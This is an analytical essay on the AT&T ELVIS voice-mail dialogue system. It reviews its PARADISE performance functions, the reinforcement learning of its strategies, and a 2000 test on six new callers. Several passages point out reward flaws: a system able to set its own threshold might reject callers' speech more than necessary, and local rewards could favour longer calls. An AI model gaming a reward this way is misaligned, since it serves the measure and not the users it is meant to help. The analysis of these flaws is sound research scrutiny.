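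Fromer found this weight nonintuitive too, and left the question for future work. She suggested that it might reflect a trade-off between terms, or that rejections might work like help messages. ELVIS's prompts give the second idea some support. When ELVIS failed to understand an SI caller who was choosing how to select her messages, it told her so and repeated the options (sender, subject or order of arrival), so a caller who had been guessing now knew what to say. The MI version was less helpful. In one of Walker's sample dialogues, it only asks the caller what she wants to do with her messages.

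If that were the main reason, you might also expect positive weights for timeouts and help requests, since they too led ELVIS to tell callers what they could say, but neither is in any of the four formulas. This isn't decisive, because callers who fall silent or ask for help may already be having a bad time, which could cancel out the benefit of the help.

The way Walker calculated MRS suggests another explanation, though this is an inference that neither she nor Fromer makes. In the 2000 paper, MRS combines the accuracy of what ELVIS understood with the number of rejections. Walker doesn't say how they are combined, but suppose a rejected utterance counts as one that ELVIS failed to understand. If two callers each say ten things and ELVIS gets eight right in each call, both calls have an MRS of 0.8. In one call, ELVIS rejects the other two utterances. In the other, it accepts two wrong guesses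 and, for example, opens Lee's messages when the caller asked for Kim's.

The first caller has to repeat herself twice, while the second has to notice each mistake, undo it and start again. So at the same MRS, more rejections would mean fewer errors that ELVIS failed to detect, which callers would have good reason to prefer.

This explanation is less certain for the thesis, where Fromer describes MRS as average accuracy and doesn't mention rejections. If she scored rejected utterances on the recogniser's guess at what was said, the explanation still holds, because a rejection would have stopped ELVIS from acting on a bad guess. If she left those utterances out, more rejections at the same MRS would only mean more trouble, and the weight would remain unexplained. A regression that counted rejections and undetected errors separately could have settled the question.

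### What the 2000 formula rewards

With its normalisation written out, Walker's formula is:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\mathcal{N}(\text{Comp}) + 0.54\,\mathcal{N}(\text{MRS}) - 0.09\,\mathcal{N}(\text{barge-in rate}) + 0.15\,\mathcal{N}(\text{rejection rate})$$

To see what it implies, start with the value of completing the task. Callers reported success in 85 per cent of the training dialogues. For a yes-or-no measure with that average, the standard deviation is

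$$\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15} \approx 0.36$$

A change in Comp from 0 (failure) to 1 (success) is 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 standard deviations. With a weight of 0.27, this adds about 0.76 to the score. An improvement in MRS of 0.76 / 0.54 = 1.4 standard deviations would add the same amount.

A failed call can therefore earn a higher reward than a successful one. Suppose one caller finds her message, but ELVIS often misrecognizes her speech, and her MRS is one standard deviation below average. Another caller gives up without finding his message, but his MRS is one standard deviation above average. Both callers have average barge-in and rejection rates.

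| | Completed, poor recognition | Not completed, good recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Comp | 0.11 | −0.64 |
| MRS | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Total | −0.43 | −0.10 |

The second call scores higher. How often ELVIS would get such a pair of calls depends on how much MRS varies. Walker's table of results gives the average MRS, 0.82, but not the standard deviation. Since MRS can't exceed 1, calls far below the average are more likely than calls far above it.

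If the first call's rejection rate had been one standard deviation above average, its score would have risen by 0.15, to −0.28. A system that could set its own confidence threshold might therefore learn to reject callers' utterances more often than necessary. If rejections lower MRS, the weight on MRS would counteract this incentive, but the designers would be relying on the balance between two estimated weights.

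ELVIS couldn't raise its rejection rate directly, because its rejection threshold was preset and its rejection messages were the same throughout the experiments. It could only choose between strategies that happened to produce more or fewer rejections. The rate was 8 per cent with MI and 4 per cent with SI, so the rejection term raises MI's predicted satisfaction somewhat, while MI's much lower MRS reduces it.

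The barge-in term is small, and its sign is open to question. A caller might interrupt because ELVIS is telling her something she doesn't want to hear, which would fit the negative weight, but the team had earlier taken the SI interns' growing number of interruptions as a sign of confidence. The published barge-in rates also contain an error. Walker's table gives averages of 0.08 for SI calls, 0.09 for MI calls and 0.18 for all the training calls together, but an overall average must lie between the averages of the two groups. Dividing the average number of barge-ins by the average number of system turns gives about 0.15 for SI and 0.17 for MI, so 0.08 and 0.09 are probably the wrong figures. If the regression used the same faulty rates, the weight of −0.09 could be inaccurate.

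Applying the formula also takes more human work than the original idea suggested. The formula removed the need for a satisfaction survey, but Comp was the caller's answer on a web form, and someone had to compare recordings with ELVIS's logs to calculate MRS and check the recordings for barge-ins. Of the four terms, only the rejection rate came entirely from the logs. This was no great obstacle in a one-off experiment, but it would be for a system meant to keep learning from its everyday calls. Walker acknowledged that such learning would have to wait until a program could calculate or approximate the score.

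### Predicting new calls

Walker used tenfold cross-validation to check whether the formula would hold for dialogues it had not been fitted to. She repeatedly fitted the weights to a random 90 per cent of the dialogues and tested the result on the remaining 10 per cent. The average R-squared was 0.37 on the dialogues used for fitting and 0.38 on those held out. Since the two were statistically indistinguishable, she assumed that the formula would work for new ELVIS dialogues.

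The result rules out serious overfitting, which was unlikely anyway with four weights and nearly 200 dialogues. It is less informative about new callers because Walker sampled dialogues rather than people, so a caller's first and third calls could be used for fitting and her second for testing. Holding out all of a person's calls would have been a stricter test. Each held-out set also had only about 20 dialogues, and the standard error of 0.06 is consistent with a true R-squared from about 0.26 to 0.50.

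The interns' calls had already tested the 1997 formula harder, though the team doesn't describe them as a test. When Walker and colleagues applied the formula to the first 12 people's calls, SI averaged 0.21 and MI −0.21. But MI's score rose from −0.27 on the first call to 0.13 on the third, so they expected it to overtake SI with more practice. The MI interns' recognition scores and turn counts then improved in much the same way. According to the formula, their satisfaction should have risen, but their ratings hardly changed.

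One explanation is that the formula described differences between people better than it described changes over time. A caller whom ELVIS understands well may rate it higher than a caller it understands poorly, even if neither caller's ratings change much as her calls improve. A formula used as a reward needs to predict how ratings respond when the system changes its behaviour. The interns' results are limited evidence against the formula, because the interns were different people using a faster version of ELVIS, and a small rise in their satisfaction could have gone undetected.

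### Using the formula for other systems

Even within the ELVIS project, the team relied on a formula transferring from one group of users to another. The test statistic printed with the 1998 formula shows that it was fitted only to the interns' calls. Walker and colleagues appear to have used it to score the students' calls too, although the students had a tutorial first and never used the MI version. Fromer's pooled formula avoided this problem.

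In *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000) tested whether such formulas work for other systems. They fitted models to data from three spoken dialogue systems and measured how well the models predicted satisfaction across systems, experimental conditions and groups of users. They report that the models generalised well. In her own 2000 paper, Walker cites this result more cautiously, as some evidence that the ELVIS reward function may apply to other systems.

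The weights need cautious interpretation because every measure is in standard deviations, so a weight depends on how much the measure varies across the calls as well as on how much callers care about it. Task success dropped out of the 1997 formula because nearly everyone succeeded. Similarly, a system with an almost perfect recogniser would produce calls with nearly identical values of MRS, and a regression might give MRS no weight even if callers hated being misheard. A learning algorithm could then adopt a new strategy that made recognition worse, because the formula would not penalise it.

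## 1998: What ELVIS learned from its first dialogues

The performance function scored each call as a whole, so it didn't show which of ELVIS's choices had helped. Reinforcement learning works that out by comparing many calls. In 1998 the team applied it to the logs of both experiments and published the results in a paper by Walker, Fromer and Narayanan and in Fromer's thesis. Both analyse the same calls and conclude that ELVIS should use the system-initiative strategy (SI), but they disagree about how it should read messages.

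### From scores to utilities

The logs list every state in a call and the strategy ELVIS used there. Walker and colleagues used them to estimate how often each strategy in each state led to each possible next state. For example, if 9 of 54 callers said nothing after the SI greeting, the estimated probability of a timeout there would be 9/54, or about 0.17. The researchers thought nobody could predict these probabilities in advance. Fromer explains that an experienced caller might interrupt the greeting with "Summarize" and get a summary, while a newcomer who says "Uh, I'd like, um, to get a summary of my messages" will probably get a rejection.

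The utility of each strategy in each state then has to satisfy this equation:

$$U(a, S_i) = R(S_i) + \sum_j M^a_{ij} \max_{a'} U(a', S_j)$$

*U* is the utility of using strategy *a* in state *i*. *M* is the estimated probability that doing so takes the call to state *j*. The "max" gives each next state the value of the best strategy available in it. *R* is a local reward for being in state *i*, which Walker and colleagues set to zero, so the only reward was the call's final score.

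Each utility depends on others, so you usually can't calculate them one at a time. Value iteration starts with a guess, such as zero for every state before the end, and applies the equation to all the states repeatedly until the numbers hardly change.

Suppose the logs held just three SI calls, with invented scores of 0.60, 0.20 and −0.05. Two callers say "read" after the greeting. The third, whose call scores −0.05, says nothing, hears a timeout message and then says "read". All three calls end there. Each call has its own final state, so the state after "read" leads to each of these final states one time in three.

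| Utility | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller has said "read" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Timeout | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SI greeting | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

On the first pass, only the state next to the endings gets a value, which is (0.60 + 0.20 − 0.05) / 3 = 0.25. On the second pass, the greeting gets two-thirds of that, because one caller in three went to the timeout state, whose value was still zero. The third pass corrects this. If three calls with the mixed-initiative strategy (MI) scored 0.10, −0.20 and −0.41, the same procedure would give MI a utility of −0.17, and ELVIS should choose SI.

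Walker and colleagues and Fromer all call this Q-learning, but the name usually refers to an algorithm that adjusts a utility slightly after each observed step, without estimating the probabilities. Fromer calls that algorithm temporal difference Q-learning. She decided against it because it updates only the states a call just visited, so it needs many more calls, and collecting thousands of conversations with real people is hard. With estimated probabilities, each call's score can affect the utilities of all the states.

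ELVIS also learned offline, so its behaviour didn't change while people were calling. The team ran the calculation afterwards, adding the calls gradually to see how the utilities developed.

Fromer also tried adaptive dynamic programming, which calculates a utility for each state instead of each strategy in a state, and got virtually identical results. The two methods should agree because they solve the same problem with the same probabilities and rewards, so the agreement is a useful check on the code but not additional evidence about what callers liked.

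### What the states had to remember

In the example, the timeout state got a utility of 0.25, although the only caller who went through it had a bad call. This happened because the calculation didn't record where her call had come from once it joined the others. If calls that used different strategies are merged in the same way, the algorithm can't compare the strategies.

Fromer illustrates this with two strategies that lead to the same state. Half the time that state leads to a state worth 0.9, and half the time to a state worth −0.3, so its value is 0.3. Both strategies then get a utility of 0.3, even if all the good calls used one of them and all the bad calls used the other. ELVIS had this problem because, whichever way it presented Kim's messages, it then used the same state to read the next message.

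She solved this by making separate copies of the later states for each strategy. Reading the next message after Read-First became a different state from reading it after Read-Choice-Prompt, even though ELVIS said the same thing in both. This keeps the scores separate but leaves fewer calls for estimating each probability.

Fromer also split each state according to whether ELVIS was giving its initial prompt, help, a timeout message or a rejection. Finally, she recorded how many of the two messages required by the task the caller had found. An experimenter knows this, but in ordinary use ELVIS could not determine what a caller was looking for.

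The speech recogniser's mistakes still end up in the log. If it outputs "Lee" when the caller says "Kim", the log shows a caller who wants Lee's messages. The standard way to handle this uncertainty is to replace each state with a probability distribution over the possible true states, but the system then has infinitely many distributions to learn about. Fromer argued that ELVIS didn't need this approach because the performance function already takes recognition and rejections into account.

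Strategies that cause misunderstandings tend to earn lower scores. But ELVIS can't learn to act differently after a misunderstanding it hasn't detected, because its record of that call looks the same as the record of a call in which it recognized the caller's speech correctly.

### Why system initiative won

In the interns' experiment, only initiative varied, and ELVIS chose it once, after the caller gave her name. ELVIS had no choices to make after that, so the "max" in the equation has only one option at each later step. The utility of SI is therefore the average score of the SI calls, as in the example. This holds even if different calls pass through the same states, because the estimated probabilities match how often the calls reached each ending.

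Walker and colleagues report utilities of 0.249 for SI and −0.174 for MI. If they standardised the measures over the interns' 108 calls, the scores average zero, so with 54 calls per strategy the two averages should be equal and opposite. The published values are not, possibly because the team stopped value iteration when the utilities changed by less than 5 per cent of the range of scores. Fromer's values, from her own performance function, are 0.247 and −0.252.

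So for initiative, reinforcement learning did little more than compare two averages. The interns' ratings had already favoured SI, and the function was fitted to those ratings. Walker later acknowledged that these experiments involved so few policies that a conventional experiment might have tested them. She mainly wanted to find out whether the method was feasible.

The lead is reasonably secure for new users. With an R-squared of 0.38, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.62 (the square root of 0.38). The gap of 0.42 is about 3.5 standard errors if all the calls are independent, and about 2 if each intern's three calls are no more informative than one.

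Walker and colleagues also observe that the algorithm needed no more than 50 calls to show the difference between SI and MI. However, they scored those calls with a function fitted to all 108, so a system starting with no data would have needed more.

SI's higher mean recognition score (MRS) accounts for nearly all of its 0.42 lead. SI callers reported completing the task slightly more often, which accounts for about 0.03 of the lead, and their calls took longer, which reduced it. MRS must therefore account for at least 0.39.

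Yet both versions used the same speech recogniser. SI raises the reward largely by limiting what callers say to things the recogniser can handle.

Callers did rate the SI calls more highly, so ELVIS's choice of SI did not result from an error in the formula. But apart from a small penalty for longer calls, the formula doesn't account for what callers lose when they can't state a whole request at once. If callers came to prefer MI with practice or a better recogniser, the team would have to collect new calls with both strategies and repeat the calculation for ELVIS to learn this.

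### Two answers about reading messages

The students' calls were meant to show how ELVIS should read and summarise messages. Walker and colleagues published the utilities for callers who had found one of the two messages, and they report that the other stages of the task implied the same policy. Fromer gives utilities for all three stages. These are the results with only a final reward:

| Strategy | 1998 paper, one message found | Thesis, neither found | Thesis, one found | Thesis, both found |
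|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-First | **0.21** | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.217 |
| Read-Summary-Only | 0.08 | **0.239** | **0.224** | **0.220** |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | 0.07 | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.037 |
| Summarize-System | **0.162** | **0.115** | **0.225** | **0.256** |
| Summarize-Choice | −0.03 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.178 |
| Summarize-Both | 0.09 | 0.101 | 0.088 | 0.032 |

Walker and colleagues give sensible reasons why these strategies did best. Read-First may start reading a message that the caller doesn't want, but she can interrupt it, so little is lost. Summarize-System spares her the question about what to include in the summary.

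In the thesis, Summarize-System still has the highest utility, but Read-Summary-Only overtakes Read-First at every stage. For callers who had found one message, the utility of Read-Summary-Only rises by 0.14 and that of Summarize-Choice by 0.12, while none of the other four utilities changes by more than about 0.06.

The likely cause is the thesis's performance function, which penalises elapsed time more heavily than the 1998 paper's function and gives credit for rejections. The version of ELVIS with Read-Summary-Only and Summarize-Choice had the fastest calls and the most rejections, at 0.97 per call against 0.84 and 0.78 for the other two. The function therefore ranked that version's reading strategy first, although it was intended to predict satisfaction and students were least satisfied with that version.

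The states may also have differed between the two analyses. Both used the same three stages of the task, but Walker and colleagues don't describe what else their states recorded, referring readers to the thesis instead. Comparing the two analyses therefore can't completely isolate the effect of the new function.

The differences are too small to establish which of the two reading strategies was better. If each strategy had about 41 calls and its scores varied as much as the interns' did, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.14. Read-First's lead of 0.13 in the 1998 paper is roughly one standard error. Read-Summary-Only's lead in the thesis is at most 0.055 and falls to 0.003. Fromer stopped value iteration when the utilities changed by less than 0.1, which is larger than any lead in the thesis.

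### Rewards along the way

Fromer had more confidence in a second set of results, in which ELVIS also received a local reward in each state. A final score arrives only after everything has happened, whereas local rewards can mark good and bad moments during the call. One option was to set these rewards by judgement, for example giving less for a state in which ELVIS rejected the caller's words. She chose to derive them from the data, using measures that she could obtain for each state:

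$$\begin{aligned}\text{Performance}(S) ={}& 0.55\,\mathcal{N}(\text{MRS}_S) - 0.09\,\mathcal{N}(\text{system turns}_S) \\ &+ 0.23\,\mathcal{N}(\text{rejections}_S) + 0.25\,\mathcal{N}(\text{completed}_S)\end{aligned}$$

The terms describe one visit to a state, and "completed" records how many of the two messages the caller has found so far. The local reward for the state is the average of this formula over all visits to it. The weights came from a regression on 232 whole calls, which had an R-squared of 0.35. Applying them to single states relies on the assumption that the PARADISE team said in 1997 should be tested. Fromer cites theories that conversations have structure at the level of subtasks. These theories support giving rewards during a call, but they give no reason to expect the same weights to hold for single states.

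SI stayed ahead of MI with local rewards, at −1.29 against −2.34. The preferred reading and summary strategies changed:

| Strategy, with local reward | Neither found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-First | **2.767** | 2.200 | 2.759 |
| Read-Summary-Only | 2.478 | 1.851 | 3.383 |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | 1.919 | **2.394** | **4.285** |
| Summarize-System | 1.542 | 3.497 | 2.205 |
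| Summarize-Choice | 0.321 | 2.751 | 2.080 |
| Summarize-Both | **1.709** | **3.547** | **2.491** |

Summarize-Both is now best at every stage, though it leads by only 0.05 when the caller has found one message. Read-First is best until the caller finds a message, and Read-Choice-Prompt is best after that. (Fromer's separate list of rankings puts Read-Choice-Prompt above Read-Summary-Only at the earliest stage, but the utilities show the opposite order.)

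ELVIS kept the same reading strategy throughout each call, so the students never experienced a switch from Read-First to Read-Choice-Prompt. The utilities compare calls that used different strategies and can't show how a caller would react to a switch during a call. A possible but untested explanation for this pattern is that a caller who has already found one message may know better what she is looking for, and so benefit more from hearing how to select it.

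The local rewards also changed what ELVIS was optimised for. The students' utilities range from 0.01 to 0.26 with only a final reward. Adding local rewards raises the range to 0.32 to 4.29, so most of each utility then comes from rewards along the way. The equation adds these rewards without discounting, so the number of states in a call matters. If a caller has found both messages but stays on the line, the "completed" term is at its maximum in every further state. Each extra state therefore adds to the total if the other terms are average, whereas the final score includes no bonus for extra states.

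This may help explain the value of 4.285 for Read-Choice-Prompt after both messages have been found. That strategy asks the caller to make another choice before she hears anything, and its calls had the most system turns, averaging 23.6 compared with 22.3 and 22.1 for the other two strategies. The difference is small, so it isn't strong evidence, but it is what you would expect if longer calls received more reward.

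The rejection term is also a problem because Fromer treated rejections as separate states, so it adds reward to a state in which ELVIS says it didn't understand. She had proposed the opposite when considering rewards set by judgement. Poor recognition in the same state may cancel the bonus, but her published results don't show the two effects separately.

Fromer also suggested how a later version of ELVIS might calculate these rewards during ordinary calls. It would use the recogniser's confidence in place of MRS, because the two correlated strongly, and count each message read as a completed subtask. She argued that even an unwanted message helps the caller by eliminating something irrelevant. But counting every message would give Read-First credit for progress when it read out one that the caller had not chosen. The reward would also rise when the recogniser assigned high confidence to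 a wrong result.

### Which utilities had settled

Fromer trusted the results with local reward because more of the utilities had converged, meaning they had stopped changing much as she added calls. She checked this with graphs and a ratio test, which divides each change in a utility by the previous change. If the ratio stays below 1, the changes are shrinking. Real calls are noisy, so she accepted a utility as converged if at least half of the ratios in the last third of the data were below 1.

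| | Converged with final reward only | Converged with local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | SI and MI | SI and MI |
| Reading | Read-Summary-Only, with neither or one message found | All strategies at all stages |
| Summaries | Summarize-System at all stages; Summarize-Choice, with neither or both found | All except Summarize-Choice with one message found |

By this test, Read-First and Read-Choice-Prompt had not converged at any stage when only a final reward was used. The thesis's ranking of reading strategies therefore depends on utilities that were still changing. For example, the utility of Read-Choice-Prompt when neither message had been found fell from 0.171 to 0.073 over the last 19 calls. Walker and colleagues also warned that their utilities for Summarize-Choice had not fully converged.

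The test is also very lenient. If the changes were random and their typical size stayed the same, each would be smaller than the one before about half the time, so a utility that wasn't converging would have a fair chance of passing. Even real convergence would show only that more calls of the same kind were unlikely to change the result, not that the local rewards measured what callers cared about.

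### Strategies tested in pairs

Fromer's table of averages for the students' calls suggests that each version of ELVIS paired one reading strategy with one summary strategy, but she also writes that ELVIS had to explore the combinations and collect enough examples of each. In 2000, Walker described ELVIS as choosing among reading strategies at random. The table's headings might be a layout error, so it helps to look at how the utilities changed as Fromer added calls.

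After the first five calls, only Read-First and Summarize-System have utilities other than zero, with or without local reward. These two share a column. Later on, the utilities of strategies in the same column tend to rise and fall together. The following values are for callers who had found both messages, with only a final reward:

| Strategies in the same column | After 80 calls | After 100 calls | After 124 calls |
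|---|---|---|---|
| Read-First | 0.128 | 0.202 | 0.217 |
| Summarize-System | 0.229 | 0.258 | 0.256 |
| Read-Summary-Only | 0.305 | 0.314 | 0.220 |
| Summarize-Choice | 0.348 | 0.307 | 0.178 |
| Read-Choice-Prompt | 0.230 | 0.165 | 0.037 |
| Summarize-Both | 0.191 | 0.128 | 0.032 |

The utilities of Read-Summary-Only and Summarize-Choice dropped at the same time, and the simplest explanation is that the students used three fixed pairs of strategies. If ELVIS had combined the strategies freely, the calls with Read-Summary-Only would have included all three kinds of summary, and there would be no particular reason for the two utilities to drop together. No published list of versions confirms the fixed pairs, but the table and the learning curves are both evidence for them.

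The utilities within a pair can still differ because a call counts towards a strategy only if ELVIS used that strategy during the call. A call from a student who never asked for a summary therefore counts only towards the reading strategy. Fromer could in principle have used such calls to separate the two effects, but calls with and without summaries would also have differed in other ways, because callers chose whether to ask for summaries and the interns had often asked for them after ELVIS misrecognized their speech.

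If the strategies were paired, the utilities can't separate the effect of one strategy in a pair from the effect of the other. The 1998 paper's choices, Read-First and Summarize-System, belong to the same pair, which the students rated highest. But the thesis's results with a final reward recommend Read-Summary-Only with Summarize-System, a combination that none of the students would have heard.

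## 2000: The learned policy tested on six new users

By the end of 1998 the AT&T team had several recommendations for ELVIS, some contradictory, and had not tested any on new callers. Walker ran such a test in her 2000 paper. She fitted the last of the four performance functions, repeated the learning calculation on a slightly larger set of calls, and asked six people who had never used ELVIS to call a version that followed the resulting policy. Their average user satisfaction score was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls. Walker reports that the increase was statistically significant (p = .047).

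This was the team's only test of a learned ELVIS policy on people whose calls were not used to train it. But the test was small, and the gain is hard to attribute to the things the performance function rewards.

### Who the training callers were

The training set had 219 calls from 73 people. Of these, 201 calls came from 67 interns and MIT students, which leaves 18 calls from six other people. The test group also had six people and 18 calls, so the training data may have included the test callers.

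Walker doesn't say who the extra six were, but her averages suggest they were the six people who had used MI in the small study before the interns, not the test callers. Callers took an average of 21.5 turns in the SI training calls, 17.0 in the MI ones and 20.0 overall, so about a third of the calls must have used MI. The interns' 54 MI calls would be only a quarter, but adding the earlier study's 18 brings the share to about a third. Those 18 calls averaged 15.3 turns and the interns' 54 averaged 17.6, which together give Walker's average of 17.0. The test callers all used SI, so adding their calls would have lowered the MI share.

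### Eighteen states and a million policies

ELVIS's dialogue manager tracked 13 variables during a call, such as whether the caller had just asked for help and how many messages matched the request. Walker counts 110,592 possible combinations of their values, though not all occur. (Multiplying the values she lists gives three times as many, so she may have left a variable with three values out of her count.) A few hundred calls would be too few to estimate what happens in each combination.

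For learning, she kept four variables: whether ELVIS knew the caller's name, which type of initiative it was using, how many of the two required messages the caller had found, and whether she was currently asking for a summary, for messages or for neither. This left 18 states:

| Point in the call | States | Strategies available in each |
|---|---|---|
| ELVIS asks for the caller's name | 1 | 1 |
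| ELVIS greets the caller | 1 | 2 |
| Caller asks for a summary, under SI | 3 | 3 |
| Caller asks for messages, under SI | 3 | 3 |
| Caller is back in the inbox, under SI | 2 | 1 |
| Caller asks for a summary, under MI | 3 | 3 |
| Caller asks for messages, under MI | 3 | 3 |
| Caller is back in the inbox, under MI | 2 | 1 |

A policy has to name a strategy for every state. One state has two options and twelve have three, so the number of policies is

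$$2 \times 3^{12} = 1{,}062{,}882$$

This is the figure Walker gives, and it makes the problem sound much larger than it was. If a policy chooses SI at the greeting, the call can never reach any of the MI states, so it makes no difference what the policy says about them. Each SI policy therefore has 3⁶ = 729 copies that behave identically. The number of policies that a caller could tell apart is at most

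$$2 \times 3^{6} = 1{,}458$$

Only 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 of these use one strategy of each type throughout a call, as ELVIS did in training. The other 1,440 change the reading or summary strategy as the caller makes progress.

With so few states, the model may also have merged calls that used different strategies, which Fromer had avoided by copying the later states for each strategy. Walker knew of this problem and writes that her four variables keep the strategies apart. They do separate SI from MI, because one variable records the initiative, but none records which reading or summary strategy ELVIS has used.

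Once callers have found both messages and gone back to the inbox, their calls are in the same state, however ELVIS read the messages. If Walker's calculation used only the 18 states she lists, the utilities for reading and summarising would mostly reflect how often each strategy moved the call into a promising state, and would depend little on the scores of the calls that used it. This would not affect the choice between SI and MI.

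### The policy ELVIS learned and the one Walker tested

The learned policy used SI at the greeting and Read-First whenever several messages matched. For summaries, it used Summarize-Both until the caller had found one of the messages, and Summarize-System after that. Walker thought this made sense because callers would benefit from full information about the inbox at the start of a call.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for changing strategy is weak. ELVIS never changed its summary strategy during a training call, so no one had experienced the sequence of strategies in the learned policy. The equation assigns each later state the value of its best strategy, as if ELVIS could have switched during the call.

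The preference for Summarize-Both at the start was also slight. Fromer had found the opposite order at that stage, by 0.115 to 0.101, so a small change in the reward could reverse the order. One such change was that Walker's performance function has no penalty for elapsed time, which would favor Summarize-Both because the students' calls with it had been the longest. The same change may have helped Read-First regain the lead it had lost in the thesis to Read-Summary-Only, whose calls were the shortest. Walker acknowledges that the choice of summary strategy had not converged.

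Walker did not test the switch because it depended on how many of the required messages the caller had found. She wanted a version that would also work outside experiments, where ELVIS would not have this information. She used Summarize-System throughout because it had the highest average utility across the stages of the call, and Summarize-Both was only slightly better at the start.

She recognised that this risked testing a policy that was not the best. As an alternative for future work, she suggested recording whether ELVIS had already given a summary, which is always available to the system. If her explanation was right, the system should then learn to use Summarize-Both for the first summary and Summarize-System for the rest.

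The tested version therefore used SI, Read-First and Summarize-System in every call. Walker, Fromer and Narayanan had already recommended these three strategies in 1998.

### The six callers

The test callers did the same tasks as the interns and students, in three calls each. The test thus covers new people but not new tasks. Walker collected the same measurements as before:

| Average per call | Training, SI | Training, MI | Training, all | Test |
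|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction score | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Comp | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rejection rate | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Barge-ins | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Barge-in rate | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| System turns | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| System turns | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |
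| Help requests | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 1.11 |

The test callers reported completing the task in 17 of their 18 calls. Their calls lasted nearly a minute longer than the average training call and had about a quarter more turns. They asked for help more often and interrupted ELVIS twice as much.

The overall barge-in rate can't be an average of the SI and MI rates, probably because Walker's table mixes two ways of calculating it. Dividing SI's 3.6 barge-ins by all 45.7 turns in a call, the caller's and the system's, gives 0.08, and the same calculation for MI gives 0.09. Dividing by the caller's turns alone gives about 0.18 for the training calls as a whole (3.7 / 20.0) and 0.30 for the test calls (7.8 / 25.8). If the table does mix the two methods this way, the overall training and test rates are comparable with each other, and the increase is real. The overall average for help requests is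 also impossible, since it is lower than the averages for both SI and MI.

Walker compared the test calls with all the training calls, about a third of which used MI. ELVIS had selected its strategies for the training calls at random or as the experimenters directed, so the comparison is with a system that was still trying out strategies, which no company would have offered to customers. Walker notes that earlier research had suggested SI might be the best choice given the speech recognition of the time. A designer could therefore have chosen it without any learning.

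Compared with the SI training calls alone, the gain is 2.8 points instead of 4.2. The other 1.4 points come from no longer using MI.

### How large the gain was

Walker doesn't give the standard deviation of the satisfaction scores, but it can be worked out from the F of 4.07 she reports. In a two-group comparison, the square root of F is the difference between the averages divided by the standard error of that difference. The difference of 4.2 points was therefore about 2.02 standard errors, so one standard error was about 2.1 points.

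The standard error in turn depends on how much the scores vary and on how many there are in each group:

$$\text{standard error} = \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}}$$

It is unclear whether Walker compared the 219 training calls with the 18 test calls, or first averaged each person's scores and then compared 73 people with six.

| | Calls | People |
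|---|---|---|
| Number in training and test | 219 and 18 | 73 and 6 |
| Implied standard deviation (points) | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| p-value for an F of 4.07 | .045 | .047 |

The published p-value of .047 fits an analysis that averages scores by person better than one that treats each call separately. A standard deviation of 8.5 would also be surprisingly large on a scale that Walker says runs from 8 to 40. Averaging by person is the sounder method, because someone who likes ELVIS on the first call will probably like it on the second. If Walker did this, the test group supplied only six data points, one per person.

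The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain then runs from barely above zero to more than 8 points. A comparison with only the people who used SI in training would probably not have been statistically significant. If their scores varied as much as everyone else's, the gain of 2.8 points would be about 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

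### Whether the performance function explains it

ELVIS learned its policy by maximising the performance function. If the method worked as intended, the test calls should have scored higher on that function, and callers should have been more satisfied as a result. Walker reports the callers' satisfaction, the most important outcome, but not the average performance score of their calls. Her table contains enough data to estimate that score roughly.

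The function has four terms. Comp rose from 0.85 to 0.94, about a quarter of its standard deviation of 0.36. With a weight of 0.27, this adds 0.07 standard deviations to predicted satisfaction. The rejection rate was the same to two decimal places, so it adds nothing. The barge-in rate rose, which lowers the prediction because its weight is negative.

The mean recognition score (MRS) fell by 0.01. Walker doesn't give its standard deviation, but we can estimate a rough upper limit from the 1998 results. In the interns' calls, MRS had a weight of 0.47, and the difference of 0.16 in MRS between SI and MI accounted for at least 0.39 of SI's lead. The standard deviation was therefore at most about 0.19. If MRS varied about as much in the larger set, the fall of 0.01 takes off about 0.03.

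The function therefore predicts a gain of about 0.04 standard deviations, before any deduction for barge-ins. The observed gain was about 0.5 standard deviations if Walker counted calls. If she counted people, it was about 0.9 standard deviations of people's averages, which is somewhat less in the function's own units because averages vary less than single calls. Either way, the function accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement.

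The function predicts that the test callers would be less satisfied than the people who had used SI in training, but they were 2.8 points more satisfied. Their lower MRS (0.81 against 0.88) reduces the prediction by at least 0.20, while their higher Comp adds only 0.05.

The policy may still have helped. The function explains only 39 per cent of the variation in ratings, and callers may have liked Read-First or Summarize-System for reasons that none of the measurements reflect. But then ELVIS would have improved through something its reward left out, and the test would be weak support for the claim that maximising the function makes callers happier.

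### The same strategies with other callers

A simpler possibility is that the six callers differed from the earlier callers. Walker says only that the six were new to ELVIS. She did not randomly assign callers to the learned or exploratory policy, so any difference between the groups could have affected the ratings.

Fromer's results suggest that the students used three fixed pairs of strategies. If so, one pair was Read-First with Summarize-System, under SI, and the students who used it had already used the version that Walker tested two years later.

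| Average per call | Students, same strategies | Interns, SI | Test callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 18.8 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| System turns | 22.3 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 345 | 329 | 369 |
| Mean recognition score | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Barge-ins | 2.7 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Rejections | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Proportion reporting the task complete | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

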